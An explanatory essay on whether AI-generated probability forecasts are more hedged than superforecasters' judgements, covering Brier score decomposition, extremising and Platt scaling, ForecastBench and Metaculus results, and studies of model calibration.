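# Are AI-generated forecasts and essays blander or more hedged than expert judgement, and how can one tell?

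## What is being compared, and how forecasts are scored

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now produce probability forecasts and analytical essays, which used to come almost entirely from human analysts. A probability forecast gives the chance, say 7%, that a yes-or-no question about the future will resolve as yes. An analytical essay explains a situation and where it may lead. Since 2024, tournaments and ongoing tests have compared models' forecasts with those of skilled people.

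Many readers find AI-generated forecasts and essays timid or generic, and suspect that a good human expert would commit to more. "Bland" and "hedged" cover several complaints, and evidence for one often doesn't support another.

Numerical hedging means stating a probability less extreme than the forecaster's own information warrants, as when a model finds evidence that makes an event 90% likely but puts the chance at 75%. Status quo bias is a different fault, in which a forecaster gives change a lower probability than the evidence justifies. It can produce numbers that look bold because they are far from 50%, such as a 2% chance of some upheaval. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) cites a case from the summer of 2026, when top human and AI forecasters saw only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem (one of seven famous problems in mathematics, each with a million-dollar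 prize) that year. Alexander counts this among the forecasts that underestimated AI progress, but the human forecasters made the same mistake, so the case doesn't point to a fault peculiar to AI.

Verbal hedging in prose is different from blandness, though people tend to confuse the two. Verbal hedging means using words that weaken commitment to a claim, such as "may", "likely" or "some argue". Blandness is a lack of specific, informative or distinctive content. "The region faces serious challenges" has almost no content despite being unhedged, while "Grain exports will probably fall by about a fifth, because the flood closed both ports" is informative even with the qualifiers "probably" and "about".

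A forecast may repeat a consensus, such as the price on a prediction market, where people bet on events and the price works as a probability. A copied price can be accurate but useless to anyone who can look it up. The rationale, the written explanation that accompanies a forecast, may also have had little to do with how the number was produced. In *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, the economics columnist Harford (2026) remarks that experts and language models "share a talent for plausible self-justification", and sees scored predictions as a way to get past it.

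### How a model makes a forecast

A chatbot will usually give a probability if asked, but tournament forecasts come from a longer procedure. Metaculus, a forecasting website, publishes the prompt it gives to its own bots. It contains the question, some background, the exact criteria for resolving the question as yes or no, and many paragraphs of news from a search service. The model must first write down how much time is left, what the outcome would be if nothing changed, one scenario that ends in No, and one that ends in Yes. It then gives a rationale and ends with a probability from 0 to 100. The prompt also reminds the model that "good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo outcome", so any lean towards the status quo in these bots' forecasts is partly a result of the prompt.

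Commercial systems build more software around the model. For Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander tried FutureSearch's system on whether the rate of colds in the US would halve by 2040. Within two minutes, it had started three subagents (helper models with narrower tasks) and read 16 websites. After five minutes and $8, it answered 7%, gave four reasons and cited 212 sources. Preseen's rival system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%. A reader can't tell from these numbers, or from their agreement, whether 7% was a hedge. It would be if the evidence warranted only 1%, even though none of the three forecasts looks timid.

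Most competitive systems also combine or adjust several answers to produce a forecast. The bot that won the spring 2026 Metaculus tournament combined several runs. According to Metaculus' *FutureEval*, most winning bot makers aggregate multiple forecasts, then adjust the result for calibration and keep it between a set minimum and maximum. Flahavan's *AI Forecasting is Quietly Reaching Human Expert Level* describes a system from the investment firm Bridgewater in which a supervising model reconciles the answers of several forecasting models, and a statistical correction then pushes the result away from 50%. So "the model's forecast" can mean the raw number from a single run or the result of all this processing. Averaging and caps can make the final forecast more cautious than any single run, while a correction can make it less cautious than all of them.

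### Who the experts are

It also matters which humans AI is compared with. In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock began collecting checkable political and economic predictions from credentialed specialists. Harford recounts that these predictions barely beat chance. Tetlock later identified superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate probability forecasts in tournaments, and AI forecasts are now usually compared with theirs. Good Judgment, a company that grew out of this research, sells superforecasters' predictions. Tetlock is president of the Forecasting Research Institute, which tests AI forecasters against superforecasters.

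Domain specialists don't always do as badly as they did in Tetlock's early work. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers a 2022 contest in which 169 people, some superforecasters and some subject experts, forecast questions about AI, climate, nuclear war and pandemics. On the 38 near-term questions that had resolved by mid-2025, the two groups were about equally accurate overall. These experts were forecasting in a tournament that rewarded accuracy, a rather different setting from a television studio or an opinion page.

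Metaculus uses a hand-picked team of ten professional forecasters, which it calls Pros, as its human benchmark. It also publishes a Community Prediction, which pools forecasts from everyone who forecasts on the site, including many amateurs. For essays, the natural comparison is with expert writers, since good forecasters may not be good writers.

The comparison also depends on whether the human score comes from one person or a crowd. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* objected that the institute had compared a single model's forecast with the median forecast of many superforecasters, when a crowd's median typically beats most of its members. That objection is somewhat weaker now that the leading AI entries also combine many forecasts.

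### The Brier score

The usual measure of accuracy for probability forecasts is the Brier score. It is the average, over all questions, of the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25 whatever happens. On the eve of the 2026 US Senate elections, for example, superforecasters gave the Democrat in Ohio an 85% chance, while prices on the prediction market Polymarket implied 74%. The Democrat won, so the superforecasters scored (0.85 − 1)² = 0.0225 on that race and the market scored (0.74 − 1)² = 0.0676. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) gives averages over 16 races of 0.086 for the superforecasters and 0.101 for Polymarket, assuming that the Democrat would win the Alaska race,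 which was still undecided.

*Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) explains that the Brier score is "strictly proper", meaning that forecasters worsen their own expected score if they state anything other than their best estimate, so the score does not reward caution for its own sake.

A Brier score is hard to interpret alone, because it depends on how predictable the questions were. *Identifiability of Neologism Dynamics from Aggregate Corpus Counts* (2026) gives an example from statistical forecasts of whether new words stay in use. The Brier score worsened from 0.067 to 0.115 between two experiments, but the share of words that survived also differed. As a result, comparing the raw scores overstated the loss of calibration and understated the loss of information.

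The standard remedy is a decomposition that Allan Murphy published in 1973, and it rests on two ideas:

- **Calibration** is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Events that a calibrated forecaster puts at 70% happen about 70% of the time.
- **Resolution** is how far the forecaster separates events that happen from events that don't.

The derivation is short, and *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) gives it in full. Take all the questions on which a forecaster states the same probability p, and let q be the share of them on which the event happens. The average squared error in that group is

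q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The first term on the right is zero when the stated probability matches the frequency. Its average over all the groups, weighted by their size, is the calibration error. The second term remains even for a perfectly calibrated forecaster, because the group still mixes events that happened with events that didn't. Now let b be the base rate, here the share of all the questions on which the event happened. The weighted average of q(1 − q) works out as b(1 − b) minus the weighted average of (q − b)², and this last average is the resolution. Hence

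Brier score = calibration error − resolution + outcome uncertainty,

where outcome uncertainty is b(1 − b). That is also the score of someone who states the base rate every time. It belongs to the questions, and no forecaster can change it.

Sharpness is how far the stated probabilities lie from the base rate or from 50%, whether or not they prove right. The complaint about timid numbers is about sharpness, which does not appear in the formula. *More on verification of probability forecasts for football outcomes* (2021) measures it as the variance of the stated probabilities. The term is used inconsistently, and *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition* (2026) follows an older usage in which "sharpness" is outcome uncertainty minus resolution, so a lower figure is better. Forecasts that are sharper than the evidence supports are overconfident, so statisticians generally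 want forecasts to be "as sharp as possible subject to calibration", a principle that *Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score* (2023) takes from Gneiting and colleagues.

### Three forecasters and a hundred questions

Suppose there are 100 questions, 60 about events with a 10% chance of happening and 40 about events with an 80% chance. We should expect 6 + 32 = 38 events to happen, so the base rate is 38% and the outcome uncertainty is 0.38 × 0.62 = 0.236.

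Forecaster A says 38% every time. Forecaster B can tell the two groups apart and says 10% and 80%. Forecaster C can also tell them apart, but says 30% and 60%. Their expected scores are:

| Forecaster | States | Calibration error | Resolution | Sharpness (variance) | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 38% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.236 |
| B | 10% or 80% | 0 | 0.118 | 0.118 | 0.118 |
| C | 30% or 60% | 0.040 | 0.118 | 0.022 | 0.158 |

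A would pass any test of calibration, since 38% of the events happen, but A knows nothing about any particular question. A is the uninformative forecaster, and a calibration chart would not show it.

C hedges. Every probability it states is 20 points too close to 50%, which worsens its average score by 0.2 squared, or 0.04. But C's resolution is the same as B's, because C sorts the questions just as well. A user with a record of past outcomes could notice that C's 30% events happen 10% of the time and its 60% events 80% of the time, and fit a formula to that record. Here, multiplying C's forecasts by 7/3 and subtracting 60 points gives exactly B's forecasts. Such corrections, which move forecasts away from 50%, are called extremising. No formula can do the same for A, because A gives every question the same probability and a formula could only replace it with another single number.

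In this case, C would have scored better with bold forecasts than with cautious ones. A forecaster who sorted the questions as B does, but rounded every forecast to 0% or 100%, would score 0.140, which is worse than B but better than C.

Real forecasts can also be poorly calibrated and still have some resolution. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), a leading model picked open conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, and stated its chance of resolving each one. On the 87 problems in the main analysis, its average stated probability was 62%, but it solved only nine (10%). Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have earned by saying 50% every time. Yet a randomly chosen solved problem had received a higher probability than a randomly chosen unsolved one about 71% of the time, so the probabilities were still useful for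 deciding which problem to try first. The model was overconfident, the opposite of C's error, so models are not always too timid when they state probabilities.

### Where accuracy stands

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, the most cited benchmark. Half of its questions come from data series such as share prices and conflict counts, and half from prediction platforms. In the institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, superforecasters still led by 0.017 Brier points, which the institute equated to about a year of AI progress. It extrapolated that LLMs would reach parity in November 2026, with a wide margin of error.

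In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* ranked a system from the company Cassi first among the AI entries. A test of whether the system was exactly as accurate as the superforecasters gave a p-value of 0.41, and entries from xAI and Google DeepMind had p-values of 0.14 to 0.16. With p-values this high, the data cannot rule out equal accuracy, but they do not show it either. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecaster median on questions from prediction platforms. The institute considers these questions closer to human judgement because they more often concern one-off events and depend less on looking up data.

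By the autumn, Harford reported that superforecasters scored 68.9 on the benchmark's index, the best specialised AI systems 68.8, ordinary people 62.8, and language models without special tuning just over 61. A perfect forecaster would score 100, and one who always answered 50% would score 50. The index is a transformed Brier score, and 68.9 corresponds to a Brier score of roughly 0.097.

Good Judgment, which has a commercial interest in the answer, replied within days in *Not So Fast*. It points out that the institute last collected superforecasts in July 2024 and has compared each new generation of AI with them ever since. Those superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas superforecasters normally discuss and revise theirs, and earlier trials found that teams beat individuals. Good Judgment also disputes the choice of questions, noting that "Will July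 2026 be the warmest July on record?" counts as a question from a prediction platform even though a climate database answers it.

According to *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), the human baseline consists of 39 superforecasters who forecast once, on 21 July 2024. Of their questions, 521 from data series and 57 from prediction platforms have resolved, and each set makes up half of the overall score. The newest models answered none of the same questions, so the institute has to adjust statistically for difficulty. The published human score on the platform questions fell from 80.3 to 75.6 between April and August 2026, although no human forecast had changed, because the newer questions in the pool were harder and the index rescales all scores to the pool.

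The institute had disclosed the main weakness itself in the same July post, and announced a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026. Until those forecasts are in, ForecastBench supports the claim that the best AI systems roughly match superforecasters who work alone and answer once, but not any claim about superforecasters at their best.

Metaculus avoids the frozen baseline. In its FutureEval tournaments the Pros and the bots answer the same questions in the same months, and the organisers hide the Pros' forecasts from the bots. The spring 2026 comparison used 99 shared questions and took the median of each team on yes-or-no questions. For the summer round, Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the ten Pros beat the team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, with a two-sided p-value of 0.935. These are not Brier points. Metaculus scores a forecast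 relative to other forecasters, and *What AI forecasting strategy works best?* explains that the comparison is with the geometric mean of the peers' forecasts. The earlier seasons give a better sense of scale:

| Season | Bot team's score against the Pros |
|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The gap between human forecasters and bots was large and statistically clear in mid-2025 but had nearly closed a year later, even though the humans could also have improved in that time. Some individual humans still lead. In the summer, four of the ten Pros beat every bot, down from nine in the spring.

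These results are for the best AI systems. A team of all 274 bots in the summer tournament scored −12.08 against the Pros. Someone who asks an ordinary chatbot a question gets a result closer to Harford's 61 than to 68.8, although Alexander put general-purpose models only about six months behind the specialists in November 2026.

### Why a tie does not settle the question of hedging

An AI system can be as accurate as superforecasters and still be hedging, and the decomposition shows how. A fourth forecaster, D, answers the same hundred questions without hedging but has done only part of the reading. On 65 representative questions D recognises the group and says 10% or 80%, and on the other 35 D falls back on 38%. D is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.159. C, who could tell the groups apart on all 100 questions but hedged every answer, scores 0.158, so the two are effectively tied on the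 leaderboard. If C were an AI system and D a superforecaster, the tie would hide that the AI could tell the groups apart on more questions, and a simple correction for its hedging would put it well ahead.

Two forecasters can also tie while making opposite errors. If events happen nine times in ten, a forecaster who always says 95% and one who always says 85% both get an average Brier score of 0.0925. The bolder one wins narrowly on most questions and loses heavily on the rest. Metaculus found a similar pattern in the spring tournament, where the Pros outscored the bots on 64% of the questions but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. Bots that were more cautious than the Pros would produce this pattern, but so would bots that occasionally found a fact the Pros had missed, and we can't distinguish the two explanations from the scores alone.

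Mild hedging also adds little to the score, because the penalty is the square of the distance a forecast is moved. Pulling every forecast five points towards the middle adds 0.0025 to the score of an otherwise calibrated forecaster. Ten points adds 0.01, which is less than the gap that the Forecasting Research Institute once equated to a year of progress. A reader would surely notice the difference between 80% and 90%, but it might not be detectable on a leaderboard with overlapping error margins.

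A worse score also isn't safe evidence of hedging. Untuned models score worse than superforecasters on ForecastBench, but this may be because they give overly cautious probabilities, because they lack relevant information, or because they are overconfident. De Neufville (2026), a forecaster who works with Preseen, writes in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that current AI agents are "sometimes too confident in their reasoning".

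Single cases don't help much either. Good Judgment emphasizes the US Federal Reserve's September 2025 meeting, before which superforecasters held at 100% for a rate cut while the market was in the low 90s and an AI system dipped below 90%. The Fed did cut rates. The AI's forecast may have been hedged, but if forecasts like that one fail one time in ten, 90% was the right probability and 100% was lucky. It would take many such meetings to find out. Even the 57 resolved platform questions behind ForecastBench's human baseline, if sorted into ten groups by stated probability, would leave fewer than six per group on average.

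## Are the probabilities too close to 50 per cent?

A long record of forecasts can reveal numerical hedging that a single forecast cannot. Suppose a model gave a 70% probability to each of several hundred events, and 85% of them happened. Its evidence was good enough to pick out events that happen 85% of the time, so it hedged by 15 percentage points.

A forecast is hedged if it is closer to 50% than the forecaster's own information justifies. A forecaster who gives 50% to a fair coin landing heads isn't hedging, and neither is a model that finds almost nothing about an obscure by-election and stays near the base rate, say at 60%. A better-informed forecaster may be right to give 90% on the same question. To match that forecast, the model needs to find more information. Raising its 60% to 90% by formula would be a mistake, because when it gives 60% on so little information, the event happens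 only about 60% of the time.

A calibration check can't detect some kinds of hedging. Suppose a model can distinguish events with a 2% chance from events with a 12% chance, but avoids very low numbers and gives 7% to both. If the two kinds are equally common, 7% of these events happen and the calibration error is zero. But the model's Brier score is 0.0025 worse than if it had given 2% and 12%, and no formula can recover the lost distinction from the forecasts. Formulas can only detect squeezing, where the forecasts stay in the right order but the distances between them shrink.

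### Extremising as a test

The hedged forecaster C in the previous section needed only a straight-line correction. That worked for C's two stated probabilities, but the same line would turn a forecast of 20% into −13%. Forecasters usually stretch the log-odds instead. The odds of an event are p/(1 − p), so a probability of 80% means odds of 4 to 1. The logarithm of the odds is zero at 50%, positive above it and negative below it, and it has no upper or lower limit. Extremising multiplies it by a constant d:

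new log-odds = d × old log-odds.

A forecast of 70% has odds of 2.33 and log-odds of 0.847. If d is √3 (about 1.73), multiplying the log-odds by d gives 1.468, which corresponds to odds of 4.34 and a probability of 81%. The same calculation turns 20% into 8% and leaves 50% unchanged. A value of d below 1 would move forecasts towards 50%.

Platt scaling, a standard technique in machine learning, usually adds a second constant that shifts all the log-odds up or down. The multiplier corrects hedging or overconfidence, and the shift corrects a general tilt towards Yes or No. Without the shift, Platt scaling of log-odds is the same as extremising, and forecasting researchers often use the two names interchangeably.

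If a d above 1 improves the Brier score on new questions, the forecasts were probably hedged. The questions have to be new because anyone who chooses d after seeing the outcomes can nearly always find a value that improves the score a little. A bias in one direction can also look like hedging. If a model's low forecasts are all somewhat too high, extremising will lower them and improve the score.

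The reverse inference is weaker. Moving a forecast from one value to another lowers the expected squared error only if the true frequency lies past the halfway point between them. For d = √3, this gives the following thresholds:

| Stated | After extremising | The change helps if such events happen |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8% | less than 14% of the time |
| 60% | 67% | more than 63% of the time |
| 70% | 81% | more than 76% of the time |
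| 90% | 98% | more than 94% of the time |

If events that a model gives a 70% chance happen 74% of the time, the model is hedging slightly, but extremising its forecasts with a coefficient of √3 would make its score on those events worse. So when one fixed coefficient fails to improve a model's score, that is evidence against strong hedging, but the model may still be hedging mildly.

A calibration curve plots how often events happened against the probability the forecaster stated, so perfect calibration follows the diagonal. Hedged forecasts produce a curve steeper than the diagonal. For example, events given a 30% chance might happen 15% of the time, and events given a 70% chance might happen 85% of the time. Overconfident forecasts produce a curve flatter than the diagonal. The curve can also show that a forecaster is hedged in one part of the range and overconfident in another, which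 a single value of d cannot show.

### Early suspicions

In 2023 Schoenegger and Park entered GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, in a real forecasting tournament. They report in *Large Language Model Prediction Capabilities* that it did no better than answering 50% to every question. They suspected that its forecasts were pulled towards 50% and tested for this, but the data did not support it. A Brier score near 0.25 is compatible with very bold forecasts. Always answering 50% scores 0.25, but so does always answering 0% or 100% and being right three times out of four.

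Halawi and colleagues came closer to matching the human crowd in *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (2024), using a system that gave GPT-4 news articles. They found that the models tended to avoid extreme probabilities, such as those below 5%, even when the evidence supported them, which they attributed to safety training. Their explanation became the standard account of AI hedging. But this behaviour resembles the 7% example above, so it needn't produce any calibration error, and a better calibration curve wouldn't prove that it had stopped.

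### Bridgewater's correction

The best evidence for hedging comes from Bridgewater's forecasting system. In *AIA Forecaster*, Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) write that language models "hedge too much and are too cautious". They ran OpenAI's o3 model, with access to search, ten times on each of 498 ForecastBench questions and averaged the answers. Extremising the averages, which moves them further from 50 per cent, improved the Brier score from 0.1140 to 0.1076 (with d = √3).

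The improvement of 0.0064 equals what a forecaster would gain by correcting probabilities that were all eight points too close to 50%. It is also larger than the gain from averaging runs, since a single run scored 0.1182. Most of the improvement came from forecasts between 60% and 80%, followed by those between 20% and 40%. This is expected, because the formula hardly moves forecasts near 50%, and those near 0% or 100% have little room to improve.

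Alur and colleagues took the coefficient, √3, from a theoretical paper by Neyman and Roughgarden on combining expert opinions. They didn't tune it to these questions, which makes the result more convincing than a fitted correction would be. When they instead fitted the correction to an older set of forecasting questions and applied it to the 498, the score improved only to 0.1104, a little over half the gain from √3. The forecasts were therefore hedged by this test with either coefficient, but the right amount of correction didn't carry over well from one set of questions to another.

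The hedging was also milder than in the paper's example, where a model gives 60% to an event whose true probability is 85%. Correcting that forecast would require a coefficient d above 4. The d that worked best for AIA on these questions, chosen with hindsight, was 2.27, which turns 60% into 72%.

Alur and colleagues print two excerpts from o3's reasoning as examples of hedging, but the excerpts show how hard hedging is to recognise in a single case. In one, the question was whether an index of US corporate bonds would rise over a month. o3 cited the index's record of rising in roughly 61% of months, considered 62%, listed several reasons for doubt and settled on 60%. The index did rise, but 60% is a good forecast for something that happens 61% of the time.

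The other question was whether the swimmer César Cielo would still hold the 50-metre freestyle world record a month later. The record had stood for 14 years, and in its last step the model lowered its forecast from 98% to 97% to "hedge these low-but-non-zero unknowns". This is openly a hedge, but the month included the Paris Olympics, which made a new record more likely than in an ordinary month, and the change worsened the model's Brier score by only 0.0005.

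### Evidence in the other direction

A year later, *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) applied the same formula to a newer model, OpenAI's GPT-5.1. The model had access to web search and answered 1,587 ForecastBench questions from May to July 2026. Extremising with √3 made its Brier score worse, raising it from 0.1517 to 0.1542.

That is a small deterioration, and Yuan and colleagues don't test whether it is statistically distinguishable from zero. They use extremising only as a baseline for their own method, which trains a second model to reconcile related forecasts. Given the thresholds above, GPT-5.1's forecasts might still have been a few points too close to 50 per cent. But if they had been as hedged as o3's apparently were in the Bridgewater study, extremising by √3 should have improved them.

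They also tried pulling GPT-5.1's forecasts towards the average for a group of related questions. This improved the score by 0.9% when they used probabilities but worsened it by 2.3% when they used log-odds. Evidently, a uniform push in either direction wouldn't fix GPT-5.1's errors.

Two studies with calibration curves found overconfidence. Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, tested 12 models on 464 Metaculus questions from the second half of 2024, giving each model summaries of news articles. Most models were overconfident, especially when they gave high probabilities. Qwen3-32B, a fairly small open model from Alibaba, gave probabilities near 100% to a group of events, only half of which happened. GPT-4.1's probabilities were close to the actual frequencies up to about 70%, but above that, events happened much less often than it predicted.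 The models were reasonably well calibrated on events to which they gave less than a 10% chance.

*Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (Dai, Teehan and colleagues, 2026) used 1,614 questions from Metaculus and Polymarket that resolved between August 2025 and January 2026. Its curves again show that the models' stated probabilities were overconfident. The average gap between stated probability and observed frequency was about 10 percentage points for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for Qwen3-8B, the weakest of the four models in the main comparison.

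Dai and colleagues then fitted a form of Platt scaling to earlier questions from the same two sites. Their version works on the probability itself, not the log-odds, and includes a shift, so it can correct hedging, overconfidence, or forecasts that are consistently too high or too low. It reduced Claude's average gap to about 3 points and improved its Brier score from 0.146 to 0.129. But when they applied the corrections fitted for the two Qwen models to 3,208 questions from Kalshi, another prediction market, calibration got worse for both.

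| Forecasts | Correction | Brier score before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, average of ten runs (Alur and colleagues) | d = √3 | 0.1140 | 0.1076 |
| The same forecasts | Platt scaling fitted to older questions | 0.1140 | 0.1104 |
| GPT-5.1 with search (Yuan and colleagues) | d = √3 | 0.1517 | 0.1542 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 on Metaculus and Polymarket (Dai and colleagues) | Platt scaling fitted to similar questions | 0.146 | 0.129 |
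| Qwen3-32B on Metaculus and Polymarket | Platt scaling fitted to similar questions | 0.158 | 0.142 |
| Qwen3-32B on Kalshi | The same fitted correction | 0.238 | 0.251 |

Scores in different rows can be compared only if they cover the same questions, but the changes within each row show how much the answer depends on the model and the questions.

The forecasting system in Murphy's *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), built on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, showed no clear sign of either hedging or overconfidence. On 400 ForecastBench questions, Platt scaling produced no statistically clear overall gain. Murphy also tested a rule that could pull the average of several runs towards 50% when the runs disagreed. The best setting, tuned on runs that hadn't seen any crowd forecasts, was no pull at all.

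In preliminary tests, correcting the probabilities given by Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, slightly improved its score. Platt scaling added 0.72 points on ForecastBench's 100-point index when the model could see the crowd forecasts, and 1.48 when it couldn't. A version with a separate shift for each source of questions added 0.98 and 1.80. This suggests that a model's errors differ between types of question, such as share prices and politics. But the separate shifts raise or lower a source's forecasts together rather than moving them away from 50%, so the result doesn't establish that a model's forecasts are too close to 50% on one source and too far from it on another.

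Most of these models date from 2024 and 2025, and GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are also well behind the frontier of late 2026. The calibration curves in particular describe older models, so they don't show whether the systems that now roughly match superforecasters are hedged. But they do rule out the general claim that language models put their probabilities too close to 50%.

### Does training make models cautious?

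Alur and colleagues attribute the hedging they found to reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this stage of training, people compare a model's answers, and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. This could discourage extreme numbers, because a rater who sees a confident statement turn out wrong will mark it down, but may not notice when a cautious one could have been bolder.

The explanation is plausible, but they do not test it. A good test would give a model the same questions and the same research before and after this stage of training. Without one, the main evidence is indirect and not very favourable. Chatbots are normally trained on human preferences, yet most of those that Lu and Dai and colleagues tested were overconfident. If such training affects forecasts, the effect is not strong enough to make every model underconfident.

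Training a model to forecast can change its calibration. Dai and colleagues included a version of Qwen3-32B that other researchers had trained on the outcomes of forecasting questions, with a reward that favours honest probabilities. On the Metaculus and Polymarket questions, its average calibration gap was under 5 points, compared with 11 for the ordinary model. On Kalshi questions, the trained version did worse, with a gap of 16 points compared with 10. Even a model trained directly to state good probabilities may have learned to do so for only one kind of question.

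### Weak research

A model that finds little evidence should stay near the base rate. A reader might mistake this justified uncertainty for timidity, but the remedy would be better research. In practice, models with little evidence don't reliably give moderate probabilities. When Alur and colleagues switched off search, their system scored 0.36 on 64 live prediction-market questions, far worse than it would have scored by answering 50% every time. It could only score that badly by making confident forecasts that turned out wrong.

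So a lack of information seems to have made the system overconfident, and differences in information may also explain part of the conflict between the studies. Lu's models worked from short summaries of up to 30 articles that a news service had selected, whereas Bridgewater's system chose its own searches and followed up on what it found. A better-informed model can better distinguish events that will happen from those that won't, but it will look hedged if its probabilities don't move far enough from 50 per cent to reflect that. None of the studies measured the best d at different levels of research quality, so this explanation remains a conjecture.

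### Prompts and ways of asking

The wording of the prompt can move the same model's probabilities toward or away from 50%. Lu gave the models the same news articles with a second prompt, which asked them to write a scene in which the well-known forecasters Nate Silver and Philip Tetlock discuss the question on the day it resolves. With this prompt, the two Claude Sonnet models became extremely underconfident, giving about 50% to events that happened 80% of the time. The newer model's Brier score worsened from 0.181 to 0.235.

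Most models did worse with the fictional prompt, including o3, whose score went from 0.135 to 0.199. A reader who asks for a scenario or a story may also get a much more hedged forecast than one who asks for a number. This effect of the prompt is hard to reconcile with the idea that training has made caution a fixed trait of the model.

Milder changes may do much less. Alur and colleagues report that simple changes to the prompt were largely ineffective against hedging, so they used a formula instead. Yuan and colleagues warned GPT-5.1 in its prompt that the scoring would penalise overconfidence, but did not mention that the Brier score also penalises excessive caution. These were the forecasts that extremising made worse, though one might expect such a warning to produce hedged forecasts.

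One can also get a forecast from a language model without having it write a percentage. Before writing each word, the model assigns a probability to every word that could come next, so one can ask a yes-or-no question and compare the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". If the result differs from the written percentage, that does not necessarily mean the percentage is a hedged version of the model's real belief.

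Dai and colleagues compared hidden and written probabilities in three open models. For Meta's Llama-3.3-70B, the hidden probabilities scored 0.265 and the written ones 0.157 (lower is better), and the average calibration gap was more than twice as large for the hidden ones. The model's reasoning often pushes the hidden probability close to 0% or 100% before it answers. The written percentages were more moderate and much closer to the truth, so a gap between the two numbers is not a sign of hedging.

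### Averaging several runs

Averaging produces moderate numbers even if no single run is moderate. Murphy gives the example of a question about whether the website WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" by July 2025. Five runs of the same system made different searches and reached quite different conclusions. Their average was 57%, although one run found that the site used old static maps and gave only 28%. The site didn't make the change. A reader who saw only the 57% might have mistaken the disagreement between runs for a typical AI hedge.

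Technical failures have a similar effect. If four runs give 95% and a fifth crashes and counts as 50%, the plain average is 86%. Averaging the log-odds instead gives 91%, since this method keeps forecasts further from 50% when the runs mostly agree. Murphy found that it had a small advantage.

Despite this, averaging nearly always improves the score, because it cancels random errors. This could reconcile the Bridgewater result with the later failure of the same formula. Alur and colleagues stretched an average of ten runs, in which much of the noise had already cancelled. The later study applied the formula to a single run of GPT-5.1, which magnified the run's random errors along with any information it contained. Averaging ten runs improved GPT-5.1's score from 0.1517 to 0.1417, so a single run contained a good deal of noise.

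The contradictions between GPT-5.1's answers suggest the same. The probabilities of an event and its opposite should add up to 100%. If a model gives 70% to one and 45% to the other, extremising turns them into 81% and 41%, and the excess over 100% grows from 15 points to about 23. In Yuan and colleagues' data, extremising increased this kind of error by 61%, whereas averaging ten runs reduced it by 76%.

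One passage in Yuan and colleagues describes the forecasts they stretched as an "ensemble mean", which would make them averages after all. If so, the formula did more harm than the headline figures show, since the average alone scored 0.1417, and noise would be a poor explanation for that harm. Averaging doesn't always cure miscalibration, either. In tests by Dai and colleagues, averaging ten runs of Qwen3-32B still left an average calibration gap of almost 10 points.

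How much averaging moderates a forecast also depends on the system. In Murphy's tests with Gemini 3.1 Pro, making the model keep a running summary of its evidence reduced the typical spread between runs on prediction-market questions from 9 percentage points to 3. When runs agree that closely, averaging them changes the forecast little, so any remaining caution must have another cause.

Fixed limits on probabilities visibly keep some forecasts closer to 50%, but the effect is minor. Murphy's system cannot submit anything below 2% or above 98%. The difference between 98% and 99.9% may matter a lot to a reader, for instance in judging the risk of a disaster, but giving 98% to an event that is certain to happen worsens the Brier score by only 0.0004.

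### Human forecasts also need stretching

Researchers extremised the forecasts of human crowds before they applied the method to language models. Baron and colleagues gave the usual justification in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (2014). The first reason is that errors near the ends of the scale are lopsided. Someone who ought to say 97% can be too high by at most 3 points but too low by far more, so the mean of many such forecasts ends up too close to 50%. Taking the median largely avoids this.

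The second reason also applies to medians. Suppose three people start from 50%, and each finds a separate piece of evidence that justifies 70%. Their mean and median are both 70%. Someone who had all three pieces of evidence, and knew they were independent, would multiply the three odds of 2.33 to 1 and arrive at 93%. The combined forecast is therefore too close to 50%, even though none of the three people was hedging.

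Alur and colleagues checked how far the superforecasters' forecasts needed to be stretched away from 50% on the same 498 questions. The best coefficient was 1.72 for the median of about eight superforecasters per question and 2.27 for AIA. A superforecaster median of 70% should therefore have been about 81%, and an AIA forecast of 70% about 87%. By this measure both were too close to 50%, and AIA's forecasts needed the larger correction.

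The AI's higher coefficient suggests that its individual runs were cautious, especially because ten runs of one model probably share more of their evidence than eight people do. That would give less reason to move the AI's pooled forecasts away from 50 per cent. But the researchers chose both coefficients knowing the outcomes, and they give no margin of error for either. They also report that AIA with the standard √3 beat the superforecasters even when the human forecasts received their own best correction, so AIA's lead on these questions wasn't simply a result of correcting only its forecasts.

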